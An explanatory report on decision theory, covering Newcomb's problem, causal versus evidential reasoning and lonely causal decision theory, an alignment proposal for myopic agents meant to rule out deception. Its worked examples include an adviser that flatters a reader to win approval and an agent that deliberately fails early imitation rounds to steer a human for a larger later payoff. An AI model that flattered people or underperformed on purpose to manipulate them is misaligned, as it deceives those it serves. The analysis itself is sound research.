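# Can an expected-utility maximiser decide by a causal model it knows to be false?

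## Expected utility, causal models and the question

An expected-utility maximiser scores each of its options by the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probability, and takes the option with the highest score. Economists, philosophers and computer scientists all use it as a model of rational choice. People usually think of such an agent as having two separable parts, its values and a causal model of how its acts influence the world. Ordinarily the agent believes its causal model. In a handful of proposals, the agent still maximises expected utility but uses a causal model it knows to be false, for example one in which its acts never affect what other agents decide. Some of these proposals come from decision theory and game theory, and one comes from AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people want.

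To get the expected utility of an act, take each possible outcome, multiply its utility by its probability if the agent does the act, and add up the products:

EU(a) = Σ P(o | do(a)) × U(o)

Here a is the act, the sum runs over the possible outcomes o, and U(o) is a number that measures how much the agent values o. The "do" needs explaining, and most disagreements among decision theorists are about it.

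*Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, a chapter of the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, gives the example of a student deciding whether to study for an exam. If she studies, passing is worth 1 to her and failing −8. If she doesn't, passing is worth 5 and failing −2. She is 90% confident that she will pass if she studies and 20% confident if she doesn't. Studying therefore has an expected utility of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1, and not studying has an expected utility of 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6, so she should study.

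The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* explains that, because studying raises the probability of passing, the following argument for not studying fails. The student will either pass or fail. If she passes, she would rather not have studied (5 beats 1), and if she fails, she would also rather not have studied (−2 beats −8), so she should not study. Another way to describe the mistake is that she has maximised expected utility correctly, but with a model in which studying has no influence on the result. If both options have the same chance of a pass, whatever that chance is, not studying has the higher expected utility. Her choice is indefensible because she knows that studying helps. The proposals at issue have an agent deliberately do something of the same form.

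### Causal graphs and interventions

A causal model represents such assumptions with a graph and a rule for each variable. The graph's nodes are the variables, and its arrows run from causes to effects and never form a loop. Each rule specifies the variable's probabilities given the values of its direct causes. A decision node is a variable whose value an agent chooses.

The standard test case is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick presented in 1969. An agent stands before a transparent box with £1,000 in it and an opaque box that holds either £1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone or take both. Earlier, a predictor with an excellent record guessed what the agent would do, and it put the million in the opaque box only if it expected the agent to leave the other one. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories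 with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, draw the situation with a common cause, the agent's predisposition, behind both the choice and the prediction. In words:

- Predisposition → Choice → Payout
- Predisposition → Prediction → Payout

Suppose someone outside the model sets Choice to "both boxes". This is an intervention, written do(Choice = both). It deletes the arrow from Predisposition into Choice and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. Payout still responds, because the arrow from Choice to Payout remains, but Prediction doesn't, because its only connection to Choice ran through the deleted arrow.

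When an observer merely learns that an agent took both boxes, the arrow from Predisposition stays in place. The observer can therefore infer that the agent was probably disposed to take both, that the predictor probably noticed, and that the opaque box is probably empty. So P(million | Choice = both) is low, whereas P(million | do(Choice = both)) equals the probability of the million before anybody chose.

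An experimenter could in principle measure interventional probabilities. As MacDermott and colleagues describe it, the experimenter would find enough similar agents in the same situation, assign each an act at random, and record how they fare. The assignment has to come from outside the system, so that a predictor could not have foreseen it and prepared the boxes accordingly. There is therefore a fact about whether a causal model is right, at least for variables that somebody could manipulate, and it makes sense to say that an agent knows a causal model is false.

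### Three theories that all maximise

Evidential, causal and functional decision theorists disagree about Newcomb's problem, but they all maximise expected utility. They differ over which probabilities to use in calculating it, which amounts to disagreeing about what an act counts as influencing.

An evidential decision theorist uses the probability of each outcome given that she does the act, P(o | a), without the "do" operator. If she is 95% confident that the prediction is correct, taking only the opaque box has an expected utility of 0.95 × 1,000,000 = 950,000, while taking both has an expected utility of 0.05 × 1,001,000 + 0.95 × 1,000 = 51,000, so she takes one box. She treats her act as evidence about the prediction, without claiming to influence it.

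According to causal decision theory (CDT), an agent should judge an act by the expected utility of intervening to do it, as in the formula above. Let p be the probability that the million is already in the opaque box. The agent's choice can't change p, so taking only the opaque box has an expected utility of 1,000,000p, and taking both has 1,000,000p + 1,000. The causal theorist therefore takes both boxes, whatever p is.

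Functional decision theory is a newer view on which the agent chooses what its decision procedure does everywhere that procedure operates, including in anyone's simulation of the agent. MacDermott and colleagues suggest defining it as an intervention on the agent's decision rule instead of on the single act. Their definition also has the agent evaluate rules without first updating on what it has observed, which matters in other puzzles but not in this one. The predictor's guess depends on the rule, so changing the rule changes both the guess and the choice. With a 95% reliable predictor, the expected payoffs are again 950,000 for one box and 51,000 for two, and the functional theorist takes one box because of her rule's effect on the guess.

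A second puzzle replaces the prediction in Newcomb's problem with another agent's decision, which brings it closer to the present subject. Two prisoners sit in separate rooms, and each may confess or stay silent. In the textbook's version, both get 5 years if both confess and 1 year if both stay silent. If only one confesses, that one goes free and the other gets 8 years. Suppose a prisoner is 80% confident that her partner will choose as she does. An evidential theorist scores silence at 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × (−8) = −2.4 and confession at 0.8 × (−5) + 0.2 × 0 = −4, so she stays silent. A causal theorist confesses, because her partner can't see or hear her and confessing is better for her whichever choice the partner makes.

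MacDermott and colleagues make the prisoners two copies of one program, which shows how functional decision theory differs from both. On an ordinary physical reading of causation, changing how one copy runs does not affect the other. A functional theorist reads the intervention as changing what the program computes wherever it runs. The only possible outcomes are then mutual silence, worth −1, and mutual confession, worth −5, so she stays silent. MacDermott and colleagues admit that this approach has a serious gap, because nobody can yet say, even in principle, how an agent would find out the probabilities that follow from such a logical intervention.

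Philosophers have argued over these cases for more than fifty years, and no consensus is in sight. *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* remarks that evidential and causal theorists each accuse the other side of something like the exam student's mistake. That accusation only works if both sides accept that an agent ought to calculate with the right picture. The evidential theorist thinks the relevant probabilities are the ones she would have after learning of her act. The causal theorist thinks she has the causal structure right, and the functional theorist thinks she has the logical dependencies right. None of them recommends calculating with a picture she rejects.

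David Lewis's version of causal decision theory, from 1981, puts this assumption into the formula itself. Lewis has the agent consider a set of "dependency hypotheses", each of them a complete account of how the things the agent cares about do and don't depend causally on what it does now. Call them K₁, K₂ and so on. The expected utility of an act is then

EU(a) = Σ P(Kᵢ) × U(Kᵢ and a)

as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets it out. The weights P(Kᵢ) are the agent's own degrees of belief about its influence. A hypothesis that the agent is certain is false gets a weight of zero and drops out of the sum. So on Lewis's formula, read in the ordinary way, an agent can be uncertain about what it influences, and it can be mistaken, but it can't plan by an account it firmly disbelieves.

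### Where the question comes from

*LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory*, posted on the forum LessWrong in August 2021, proposed "lonely" causal decision theory, in which an agent calculates as if its acts had no effect on anyone else's decisions or on its own later ones. On 19 December 2021 the user lhc posted a commentary on the forum, *Don't Influence the Influencers!*, written during a training programme for alignment researchers. That commentary contains the question this report addresses.

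lhc begins by conceding the obvious complaint. Read as an account of how to choose correctly, LCDT is a lie about the world, and a capable agent would no more hold on to it than it would hold on to 2 + 2 = 5. lhc also makes the point that the evidential, causal and functional theories all maximise expected value and differ in how they model influence. Seen alongside them, LCDT looks like one more model of influence, and a bad one.

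lhc then suggests a different reading. The altered picture is less a belief than a specification of an objective, a description of how the agent wants to get things done. The commentary writes a decision theory as "what you care about" multiplied by a way of calculating which action will get it. A defender of LCDT, on lhc's account, wants to keep the whole product while rejecting any clean split into two factors that each make sense alone. And lhc asks the proposal's authors whether such a move is allowed as a general matter, or whether it is a clever trick that "pushes the consequentialism deeper" and so hides the ways in which the agent might go wrong. (Consequentialism here means selecting acts or plans for the effects the agent expects from them. It has nothing to do with the moral theory of the same name.)

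The multiplication sign is only suggestive, since lhc doesn't define an operation. But the comparison with ordinary multiplication is fair at least in that a product doesn't determine its factors. Twelve is three times four and also two times six. Similarly, an agent that never flatters might disvalue flattery, or it might value only results and believe that flattery never works, and watching it choose won't always show which.

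Decision theorists have their own reasons to take this seriously, because they often introduce probability and utility through representation theorems, which start from an agent's preferences among acts. If the preferences meet certain conditions, such as transitivity (an agent that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C), then there is a probability function and a utility function whose expected utilities agree with those preferences. James Joyce proved a version in 1999 that yields either evidential or causal decision theory, depending on how one interprets the probabilities. In this tradition the theorist reconstructs the two-part agent from choices. That helps lhc's defender, though perhaps less than it first appears. Such a theorem establishes that a suitable pair of functions exists, but not that the agent relies on those probabilities when it forecasts the weather or guesses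 what its neighbour will do next.

"Allowed" also covers several worries. A purist could deny that such an agent maximises expected utility, since the probabilities in the sum are not the ones it believes. Someone else could answer that the false model expresses an unusual value, which one should write explicitly into the utility function. An engineer would ask whether a capable agent would keep deciding this way for long. lhc worries about where the optimisation goes: if an agent can no longer seek a result by one route, it may have stopped seeking the result, or some less visible part of the system may still be looking for plans that reach it. lhc doesn't claim to know which, and by the end of the commentary is still wondering whether LCDT has only moved the core problem elsewhere.

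### An adviser who can flatter

A constructed example makes the worries easier to compare. An adviser, which could be a person or a program, has to send a reader one report. The report can be plain, with a quality of 3, or flattering, with a quality of 1. If the reader then approves of the report, that is worth a further 10 to the adviser. The reader approves of the plain report with probability 0.5 and of the flattering one with probability 0.9. The adviser knows all these numbers.

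The graph has two decision nodes: Report, which the adviser chooses, and Approval, which the reader chooses. An arrow runs from Report to Approval because the reader reacts to the report. Two more run into the adviser's utility, one from Report (for the quality) and one from Approval (for the 10). Nobody predicts the adviser's choice and no hidden common cause lies behind it, so evidential, causal and functional decision theorists all calculate the same expected utilities. Any puzzle about the adviser in later variations will therefore be different from Newcomb's problem.

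| Report | Quality | Chance of approval | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 3 | 0.5 | 3 + 0.5 × 10 = 8 |
| Flattering | 1 | 0.9 | 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10 |

The adviser flatters, although its utility function has no term for flattery. The flattering report is worse by 2 on quality, but it raises the chance of approval by 0.4, which is worth 4. That gain comes entirely through the arrow from Report to Approval. The adviser would have sent the plain report if flattery had raised the chance of approval by less than 0.2.

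## Believing a causal model and deciding by it

The adviser flatters because it scores its reports with the same causal model it uses to forecast the reader's reaction. An agent could use a different model for each job. Its predictive model is the causal model it believes and uses to learn and forecast. Its planning model is the one it uses to score its options. In an ordinary agent the two are identical. Suppose instead that the adviser plans with a copy of its predictive model that lacks the arrow from Report to Approval. In this copy, approval has the same probability whichever report the adviser sends.

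Let that probability be 0.5. The plain report then scores 8, as before, and the flattering one scores 1 + 0.5 × 10 = 6, so the adviser sends the plain report. Any other probability would lead to the same choice, because the approval term adds the same amount to both scores. But if someone asks the adviser how often readers approve of flattery, it still answers 0.9. It sends the plain report even though it knows that flattery would bring it 10 on average and the plain report will bring it 8.

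### Agents that are easy to confuse with this one

Many agents act on false causal models without knowing it. Halpern, Piermont and Vierø (2026), in *Unintended Consequences*, retell the story of a governor in British-ruled India who paid a bounty for dead cobras. He believed a causal model in which the bounty would reduce the number of snakes. Residents started breeding cobras to collect the money, some of the snakes escaped, and the number went up. The governor gave up his model when it couldn't explain what he saw.

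Their other example is an invented tribe that prays before every dawn because it believes the sun would not rise otherwise. The tribe has never skipped a day, so its model has predicted every sunrise correctly. Halpern and colleagues call this a steady state. The agent does what is best according to its beliefs, and what it observes fits those beliefs, so it has no reason to change its beliefs or its behaviour. The adviser could reach a steady state too. If it sincerely believed that readers approve half the time whatever it sends, it would send only plain reports, readers would approve half of them, and it would never find out how they respond to flattery.

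More data doesn't always correct a false causal model. In *Bayesian Networks and Boundedly Rational Expectations* (2016), the economist Ran Spiegler studied agents who fit a wrong causal graph to accurate statistics. In one of his examples, diet and health both affect the level of a chemical in the blood, but a dieter thinks that diet affects the chemical and the chemical affects health. The dieter correctly observes that dieting goes with a better chemical level, and that a better level goes with good health, but wrongly concludes that dieting improves health. Both estimates are right, so a larger sample would only make the dieter surer of them. Economists call such a model misspecified, meaning that no setting of its numbers would make it true.

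An agent might also leave out an arrow to save effort. If flattery raised the chance of approval by less than 0.2, ignoring the reader's reaction would never change the adviser's choice and would save it a calculation. The actual increase is 0.4, so the adviser loses 2 per report by leaving the arrow out. An adviser that left it out only to save effort would put it back once it noticed the loss.

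Finally, an adviser can suppose for the sake of argument that readers don't react to flattery, work out that the plain report would then be best, and send the flattering one anyway.

We can tell these agents apart with some simple tests. We can ask the agent for a forecast, or offer it a side bet, such as a ticket that costs 0.7 and pays 1 if a reader approves of a flattering report. We can also show it good data on how readers react and see which report it sends afterwards.

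| Adviser | Forecast of approval for flattery | Buys the ticket? | Report it sends after seeing the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistaken | 0.5 until it sees the data | Not until it sees the data | Flattering |
| Stuck with a graph that has no room for the arrow | 0.5 | No | Plain |
| Approximating | 0.9, if it does the calculation | Yes, if it does the calculation | Flattering |
| Supposing for argument's sake | 0.9 | Yes | Flattering |
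| Deciding by a model it knows to be false | 0.9 | Yes | Plain |

No single column is enough. By its reports alone, the last adviser looks like the one with the defective graph, and by its forecasts alone it looks like the one that merely supposes. It takes a correct forecast together with an unmoved choice to identify it. (Evidence about other matters can still move it. If it learned that the flattering report was the better written of the two, it would send that one.)

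The bet should be on how readers will take a report that somebody else has already sent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that a bet on an agent's own future act may change how likely the act is, much as a thermometer can warm the liquid it measures. A bet on how readers will take the adviser's own report would also be one more option for the adviser to score with the planning model.

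### Belief and acceptance

The adviser's attitude to its planning model is what philosophers call acceptance. Michael Bratman, in *Practical Reasoning and Acceptance in a Context* (1992), and L. Jonathan Cohen, in *An Essay on Belief and Acceptance* (1992), both distinguish it from belief. Roughly, belief responds to evidence and isn't under the believer's direct control. To accept a proposition is to adopt a policy of using it as a premise, which people can do deliberately, for practical reasons, in one setting and not another. In Bratman's example, someone planning building work assumes that the costs will come in at the top of the estimated range, but would reason differently if offered a bet on the actual cost. In Cohen's, a lawyer builds a defence on the client's innocence while privately thinking the client guilty.

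In these terms, the adviser believes its predictive model and accepts its planning model when it chooses reports. The distinction shows that this combination is coherent and even familiar, but not that it is rational. The builder's cautious premise would probably be justified by an ordinary calculation with the builder's real beliefs, because running out of money halfway through is much worse than having some left over. The adviser's real beliefs, however, imply that it loses 2 per report by accepting its premise.

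The lawyer is a closer match. The reason for arguing from a premise the lawyer disbelieves comes from how the courts work, and it would be a good reason even if the lawyer gained nothing from it. Similarly, the reason for the adviser's false premise comes from its designer, who wanted plain reports. That may be an excellent reason for the designer, but it doesn't yet give the adviser a reason to use the premise.

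### The argument from credences

One can turn this discomfort into an argument. Philosophers call an agent's degrees of belief its credences.

1. An agent that maximises expected utility needs probabilities for the outcomes of its acts.
2. These probabilities must be the agent's own credences.
3. The agent's credences rule out the planning model.

Therefore an agent that scores its options with such a planning model does not maximise expected utility. The first premise follows from the formula and the third is true by description, so the argument depends on the second.

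Whether the second premise holds depends on what maximising means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a person who is confused about bets on a coin. He assigns 40% to heads based on past tosses, but he chooses among bets as if he assigned 60%. Suppose he is offered a bet that wins him £10 on heads and loses him £10 on tails. He takes it, although it is worth −£2 at the 40% he believes. At the 60% that fits his choices, it is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = £2.

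As a calculation, the man's behaviour is faultless, since he has a probability function and a utility function and picks the option with the highest expected utility. If a theorist defines probabilities as whatever numbers make sense of an agent's preferences, nothing more is required, and the second premise is false. But under this definition, as the encyclopedia points out, the principle of maximising expected utility only requires an agent's preferences to cohere with one another. It no longer requires the man to bet in line with what he thinks about the coin. He violates the principle if it is treated as a norm, because it then does require this.

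The adviser is in the same position. It maximises in form, because its planning model supplies the probabilities it needs. Someone who watched only its choices could describe it as sincerely believing that model. Halpern and colleagues cite a representation theorem for beliefs about causal models, which Halpern and Piermont published in 2024. If we applied that theorem to the adviser's choice of reports, we would attribute to the adviser the belief that its reports do not influence readers, but its forecasts show that this attribution is wrong.

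The second premise is hard to give up as a norm. Agents are usually advised to maximise expected utility because doing so gives them the best result they can expect, given what they believe and want. That reason no longer applies if an agent uses probabilities other than the ones it believes. The adviser's score of 6 for flattery isn't an estimate of anything it expects to happen. So the purist is right that the adviser doesn't maximise expected utility in the sense that justifies doing so, but would be wrong to claim that it has no consistent procedure. A defender of the adviser has to justify its scores in some other way or argue that its real utility function isn't the one in the example.

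"The agent's own credences" could refer to P(o | a) or to P(o | do(a)), which differ in Newcomb's problem. Causal decision theorists use the second. They obtain it by deleting arrows that they may believe to be real, which looks much like what the adviser does.

### Does a causal decision theorist do the same thing?

Suppose the agent in Newcomb's problem starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that the million is in the opaque box. As a causal decision theorist, she gives taking one box a score of 0.5 × 1,000,000 = 500,000 and taking both boxes a score of 501,000. But if the predictor is 95% reliable and she learned that she was about to take both boxes, she would expect only 51,000, which is the score an evidential decision theorist gives to taking both.

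A critic could say that her planning model is also false. She believes that her predisposition affects her choice, but her calculation deletes the arrow from predisposition to choice. The score it gives to taking both boxes is about ten times what she would expect to get if she learned that she was going to take both.

The defence is that asking what would happen if someone made something true is different from asking what follows from learning that it is true. Fusco, in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, illustrates this with watches. Learning that she owns a Rolex instead of a Timex gives someone evidence that she is rich, but buying a Rolex makes her poorer. Anyone can accept both statements. Likewise, causal theorists don't deny that people who take both boxes usually find the opaque one empty. Spohn (2012), in *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, notes that they accept the predictor's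 record and then take great pains to explain why it does not belong in the calculation of expected utilities.

The gap between 501,000 and 51,000 also closes as she makes up her mind. Once she is certain that she will take both boxes, her credence that the million is there falls to 0.05. Taking one box then scores 50,000 and taking both scores 51,000, which is what she expects to get. Fusco discusses how growing confidence about an act changes an agent's confidence about what a predictor has done. The causal theorist's reason for taking both boxes still holds, since taking both scores 1,000 more at every stage.

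Some philosophers would add that the deleted arrow has no place in deliberation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Isaac Levi held that an agent who is still deliberating has no credences about what she will do. James Joyce thinks that she may have them, but that an agent who regards herself as free need not match them to her earlier evidence about her own behaviour. On either view, she can set aside the arrow from her predisposition without contradicting her beliefs, because she isn't treating her own choice as something to predict. Levi, however, rejected both causal and evidential decision theory, and thought that Newcomb's problem rests on mistaken assignments of probability to acts.

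### Agents who are certain of determinism

This defence assumes that the agent can make sense of her act changing while everything outside her influence stays the same. That is hard to do if determinism is true, because the state of the world at any past time, together with the laws of nature, then settles what she will do. On David Lewis's account of counterfactuals, to consider a different act is to consider a world with the same past until shortly before the act, when a small miracle breaks the actual laws.

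In 2014, the philosopher Arif Ahmed published an argument that causal decision theory gives terrible advice. In a draft of the argument, *Causal Decision Theory is false*, Suzie is certain of determinism and must choose between two bets on a proposition P. P is the proposition that the state of the world on Christmas Day, ten million BC, together with the actual laws, determines that she now lowers her hand.

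| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Raise hand (Bet 1) | wins $10 | loses $1 |
| Lower hand (Bet 2) | wins $1 | loses $10 |

Suzie can't influence the distant past, and Bet 1 is $9 better whether P is true or false, so causal decision theory recommends Bet 1. But if she raises her hand to take Bet 1, P is false and she loses a dollar, whereas if she lowers it, P is true and she wins a dollar. She knows that nobody in her position will ever win or lose $10, yet causal decision theory's recommendation depends on giving weight to those outcomes.

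A causal theorist might answer that Suzie isn't free if determinism is true, so no theory of choice applies to her. Ahmed replies with a version of the case in which the laws involve chance. Suppose that, given the laws, Suzie is 80% confident that the past state Q obtains if she lowers her hand, and 20% confident that it obtains if she raises it. Raising pays $3 if Q is true and loses $1 if it is false. Lowering pays $1 if Q is true and loses $3 if it is false. Raising is again better by $2 whether or not Q is true, yet on average people who raise their hands lose 20 cents and people who lower them gain 20 cents.

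Elga (2021), in *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, proves that the trouble is not limited to any particular version of the theory. He considers every theory that scores an act by supposing that the agent does it and averaging the value of the possible outcomes. Evidential and causal theories both do this, but they use different kinds of supposition. He then describes two problems for an agent who thinks that a deterministic theory D is more likely true than not.

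- In "Betting on the laws", she raises her hand to endorse D or keeps it down to deny D. She only wants to be right, so it seems clear that she should raise it.
- In "Newcomb on the past", H is the proposition that the state of the world at the start of 1900, together with D, entails that she raises her hand. She would love H to be true, and she slightly prefers to keep her hand down. This has the structure of the two boxes, so a causal theorist keeps it down.

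No theory of the kind Elga considers can give both answers. Let r be the probability of D on the supposition that she raises her hand, and let n be the probability that D is false on the supposition that she doesn't. The theory gives the first answer only if r > n. If D is true and she raises her hand, H must be true, so H has a probability of at least r on the supposition that she raises it. If D is true and she doesn't raise her hand, H must be false, so H has a probability of at most n on the supposition that she doesn't. The second answer has to hold however much she cares about H, so H can't be more likely on the supposition that she raises her hand than on the supposition that she doesn't. That requires r ≤ n, which contradicts r > n.

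Elga doesn't choose a way out. Wolfgang Schwarz had stated the underlying difficulty in 2014, in *Decision-making under determinism*: an agent controls neither the past nor the laws, but together they entail what she does, so one can't hold both fixed while varying the act.

The replies disagree about how much of this is a problem. Schwarz, in *Fixing the Past and the Laws (EDC, ch.5)*, regards the bet on the past as another Newcomb case, in which a two-boxer can accept the verdict. He adds that if a bookmaker settled Suzie's bet by looking at her hand, the payoff would depend on her act, which she does control, and causal decision theory would give the advice Ahmed wants. Only the bet on the laws troubles him, and he is tempted to conclude that the theory makes no recommendation there. Fusco questions whether the same credences apply in both of Elga's problems, because different prizes can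 change an agent's confidence that she will raise her hand, and with it her credences about the predictions and the past. McNamara, in *Causal Decision Theory, Context, and Determinism*, blames the standard reading of counterfactuals, because he thinks their interpretation varies with context more than the classic theory allows.

Other replies change which possibilities count. As Elga describes it, the method in Sandgren and Williamson's *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision* (2020) excludes combinations of an act and a causal hypothesis that conflict with the laws. Boris Kment argues in *Decision, causality, and predetermination* that an agent should evaluate an act on the assumption that it is compatible with all the facts it doesn't affect. Both proposals fit the idea behind the second premise, since they stop an agent from relying on combinations she is sure can't occur. But they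 may concede too much. *Causal Decision Theory, Two-Boxing, and Deliberation-Compatibilism* (2022) raises doubts about whether Sandgren and Williamson's theory still recommends taking both boxes in every Newcomb problem, and taking both boxes was the point of having a causal theory.

The bet on the laws does show that deleting the arrows into an act isn't always harmless. An intervention suspends whatever normally produces the act. This is harmless in Newcomb's problem, because the payout depends on what is in the boxes and what is chosen, not on how the choice came about. In the bet on the laws, the payoff depends on whether the suspended laws hold, so the supposition interferes with what she is betting on. Most decisions, and certainly the adviser's, don't have payoffs that depend on what the intervention suspends.

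### Arrows into the act and arrows out of it

The difference between the causal theorist and the adviser is easiest to see from how a causal model assigns probabilities. It multiplies together the probabilities that its rules supply, one factor for each variable. For Newcomb's problem the product is

P(predisposition) × P(choice | predisposition) × P(prediction | predisposition) × P(payout | choice, prediction)

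Under the rule as MacDermott and colleagues state it, an intervention on the choice drops the second factor and leaves the others unchanged. The dropped factor describes how the choice comes about, which is the one thing the agent is now settling for herself. She believes all the remaining factors, so she can calculate the result from her predictive model without needing a second one.

For the adviser the product is

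P(report) × P(approval | report) × P(utility | report, approval)

Intervening to send the flattering report drops the first factor and leaves P(approval | flattering) = 0.9. If the adviser also cuts the arrow from Report to Approval, it replaces that 0.9 with 0.5. The replaced factor describes the reader's behaviour, which the adviser isn't choosing, and the adviser knows that the new number is wrong. Its predictive model doesn't yield the score of 6 for flattery, so it has to get that score from a separate model.

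An experiment would show the same difference. If an outsider randomly assigned people to take one box or both after the predictor had filled the boxes, those who took both would come out 1,000 ahead on average, as the causal theorist calculates. If an outsider randomly assigned plain and flattering reports, readers would approve of 90% of the flattering ones, contrary to the adviser's planning model. So the causal theorist's scores are correct, though some philosophers think they answer the wrong question, while the adviser's score for flattery is a wrong answer to the question it is meant to address. The dispute over Newcomb's problem doesn't help the adviser either, because the evidential, causal and functional theories all give flattery a score of 10.

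All this assumes that the graph places the agent's choice correctly, and Spohn argues that the usual graph of Newcomb's problem doesn't. He distinguishes the act of taking boxes from the decision that produces it. He compares the problem to a puzzle in which a scientist offers $10,000 to anyone who, by midnight, intends to drink a toxin at noon the next day. The toxin causes a few hours of sickness, and a brain scan verifies the intention. If the decision comes before midnight, it causes both the reward and the drinking, and the sensible decision is to drink. Spohn thinks that a rational agent facing the boxes has likewise been committed all along, and that the predictor responded to this commitment. In that case the graph should have an arrow from her decision to the prediction, and she should take one box on purely causal grounds. This reverses Spohn's own position, since he had been an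 ardent two-boxer since 1976. He concedes that it sounds strange to be committed to something one has never thought about.

If Spohn is right, the ordinary two-boxer also leaves an outgoing arrow out of her causal model, but she does so by mistake and would add it if he convinced her. Lonely causal decision theory removes such arrows deliberately and leaves them out however good the agent's evidence for them is. The researcher Koen Holtman's designs for agents that plan in an altered world also remove such arrows deliberately.

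## Lonely causal decision theory

The adviser that ignores its effect on the reader is following lonely causal decision theory (LCDT). The alignment researchers Adam Shimi and Evan Hubinger proposed it in 2021 in *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory*. They wanted AI systems that never deceive people, and they expected people to be bad at catching a system smarter than themselves. They had no definition of deception precise enough to forbid deception alone. (Ward and colleagues later proposed one, based on agents' incentives to influence one another causally.) They therefore looked for a broader property that would exclude deception along with some harmless behaviour. They chose myopia, meaning disregard for some of the consequences of one's acts, because a deceiver usually has to plan ahead, behaving well now to get something later.

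The simplest kind of myopia is a time limit. Mark Xu and Hubinger, in *Open Problems in Myopia*, describe an agent that imitates a human and cares only about the present step. It would never imitate badly now to make its later imitation easier. But if an agent has to look ahead at all, Shimi and Hubinger saw no good way to decide how far. The agent is useless if the horizon is too short and can still deceive if it is too long. They also cite a finding by Krueger and colleagues that giving future rewards no weight doesn't always remove the incentive for far-sighted behaviour.

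LCDT restricts which causal paths an agent considers but not how far in the future the effects can be, so an LCDT agent may plan for effects a century away.

### How an LCDT agent decides

The agent starts with its predictive model, the causal graph it believes. The theory assumes that the graph comes with marks on the decision nodes. The agent then does the following:

1. It copies the graph.
2. On every path from its present decision to another decision node, it deletes the last arrow, which is the one that enters the other node. Its own later decisions count as other decision nodes.
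3. It gives each node that lost an arrow new probabilities. To get them, it takes a fixed prior over its own action and averages the node's old probabilities over that prior.
4. It chooses as an ordinary CDT agent would, but with the altered copy.

The altered copy is the planning model. The agent goes on learning with the original graph, in which its acts do influence other agents. In the discussion under the post, Hubinger wrote that an LCDT agent should certainly be aware of those causal chains and just shouldn't care about them. (Whether the altered copy describes a possible world is disputed. One commenter asked what the agent expects a kite-flyer to do once it has burned the kite.)

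The agent deletes the last arrow on a path rather than the first, so it can still predict its effects on things that aren't agents. Suppose the adviser prints its report, making the path run from Report to Page to Approval. The adviser cuts only the arrow from Page to Approval, so it still knows what the page will look like.

In the original version of the example, the only arrow to cut is the one from Report to Approval. Let q be the probability that the adviser's prior gives to sending the flattering report. With the same approval rates as before, the adviser fills in the reader's approval with the probability

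p = 0.9q + 0.5(1 − q) = 0.5 + 0.4q

The intuition is that the reader already has some expectation about which report is coming, and the adviser's choice now can't change it. The plain report then scores 3 + 10p and the flattering one 1 + 10p, so the plain one is 2 points ahead whatever the prior. Even an adviser that started out certain it would flatter would score the plain report at 12 and the flattering one at 10, and would therefore send the plain one, contrary to its prior.

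### When the prior matters

Shimi and Hubinger admit that they don't know how an agent should compute this prior. They add that it makes no difference in their test problems, because it can affect a choice only under two conditions:

- The agent can influence some later node by a path with no other agent on it.
- Another agent, itself downstream of the LCDT agent, also influences that node.

The adviser meets both conditions, since its utility depends on the quality of the report, which it controls directly, and on the reader's approval. But the prior matters only if the value of approval depends on which report the reader approved. Suppose approval is worth 13 for a flattering report and still 10 for a plain one. The flattering report now scores 1 + 13p, which beats 3 + 10p if p is above 2/3, which means q is above about 0.42. An adviser that expects to be plain (q = 0) scores the plain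 report at 8 and the flattering one at 7.5, so it is plain. An adviser that expects to flatter (q = 1) scores them at 12 and 12.7, so it flatters. Both priors turn out to be correct, and LCDT provides no reason to give the adviser one rather than the other.

The same trouble arises with long-term plans. Shimi and Hubinger imagine an agent that wants paperclips and could begin building a factory today. In its planning model, it can't influence its own later decision to continue the work. But if, according to its prior, it will probably continue anyway, beginning is worthwhile because its later self can build on what it has started. A commenter pointed out a dilemma for the agent's designers. If they gave it a prior on which it will never do anything again, it would start no long plans, but it also wouldn't stop to think or gather information before acting. If they gave it a realistic prior,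 it would make long-term plans again.

Another commenter thought it misleading to call such an agent myopic, and wasn't satisfied by the alternative names "selective myopia" and "agent myopia". The complaint seems fair, because an LCDT agent can plan very far ahead if its plans don't depend on changing what other agents decide.

Koen Holtman objected that the definition doesn't settle whether the prior may take earlier events into account. His corrected example is a footballer who shoots better to the left and faces a goalkeeper who remembers earlier shots. With a realistic prior, the goalkeeper in the planning model tends to dive left, so the best shot may be to the right. Holtman regarded this as a form of deception and suggested a random prior, which would remove the benefit of surprise. The reply was that an agent shooting this way reveals what it wants and hides nothing. Both positions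 are defensible because they rest on different ideas of deception, but the example shows that the choice of prior matters when designing an LCDT agent.

### The test problems

Decision theorists usually test a theory on puzzles like Newcomb's problem. Shimi and Hubinger instead devised simplified versions of tasks a developer might want done and of situations that would tempt an agent to deceive. The utilities in these problems are the agent's own, not rewards from a training process.

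In the imitation problem, a human takes action a with probability 1/4 and action b with probability 3/4, and the agent gets 1 if it does the same as the human. The agent's expected score is 0.25 for a and 0.75 for b. The human isn't reacting to the agent, so there is no causal arrow to cut, and the LCDT agent takes b, as a CDT agent would. Some other intuitive proposals for a myopic decision theory fail this seemingly trivial problem.

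In iterated imitation, an agent can score higher on average by deliberately failing to match the human in the early rounds. There are n rounds, and in all but the last the agent knows what the human will do and gets 1 for matching it. In the last round a match is worth 2n. The human acts at random in that round unless the agent has failed to match in every earlier round, in which case the human copies the agent. An agent that always matches when it can gets n − 1 from the early rounds and has an even chance of 2n in the last, for an average of 2n − 1. An agent that deliberately fails every early round gets nothing from them but is sure of 2n at the end. With ten rounds, matching whenever possible is worth 19 on average and deliberate failure is worth 20.

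Evidential and causal decision theorists would both fail on purpose. An LCDT agent plans with a model that omits the arrows from its early decisions to the human's last action and to its own later decisions. In that model, failing a round loses 1 and gains nothing, so the agent matches the human every time, even though its predictive model implies that doing so forgoes 1 on average. In the last round it is indifferent between its options.

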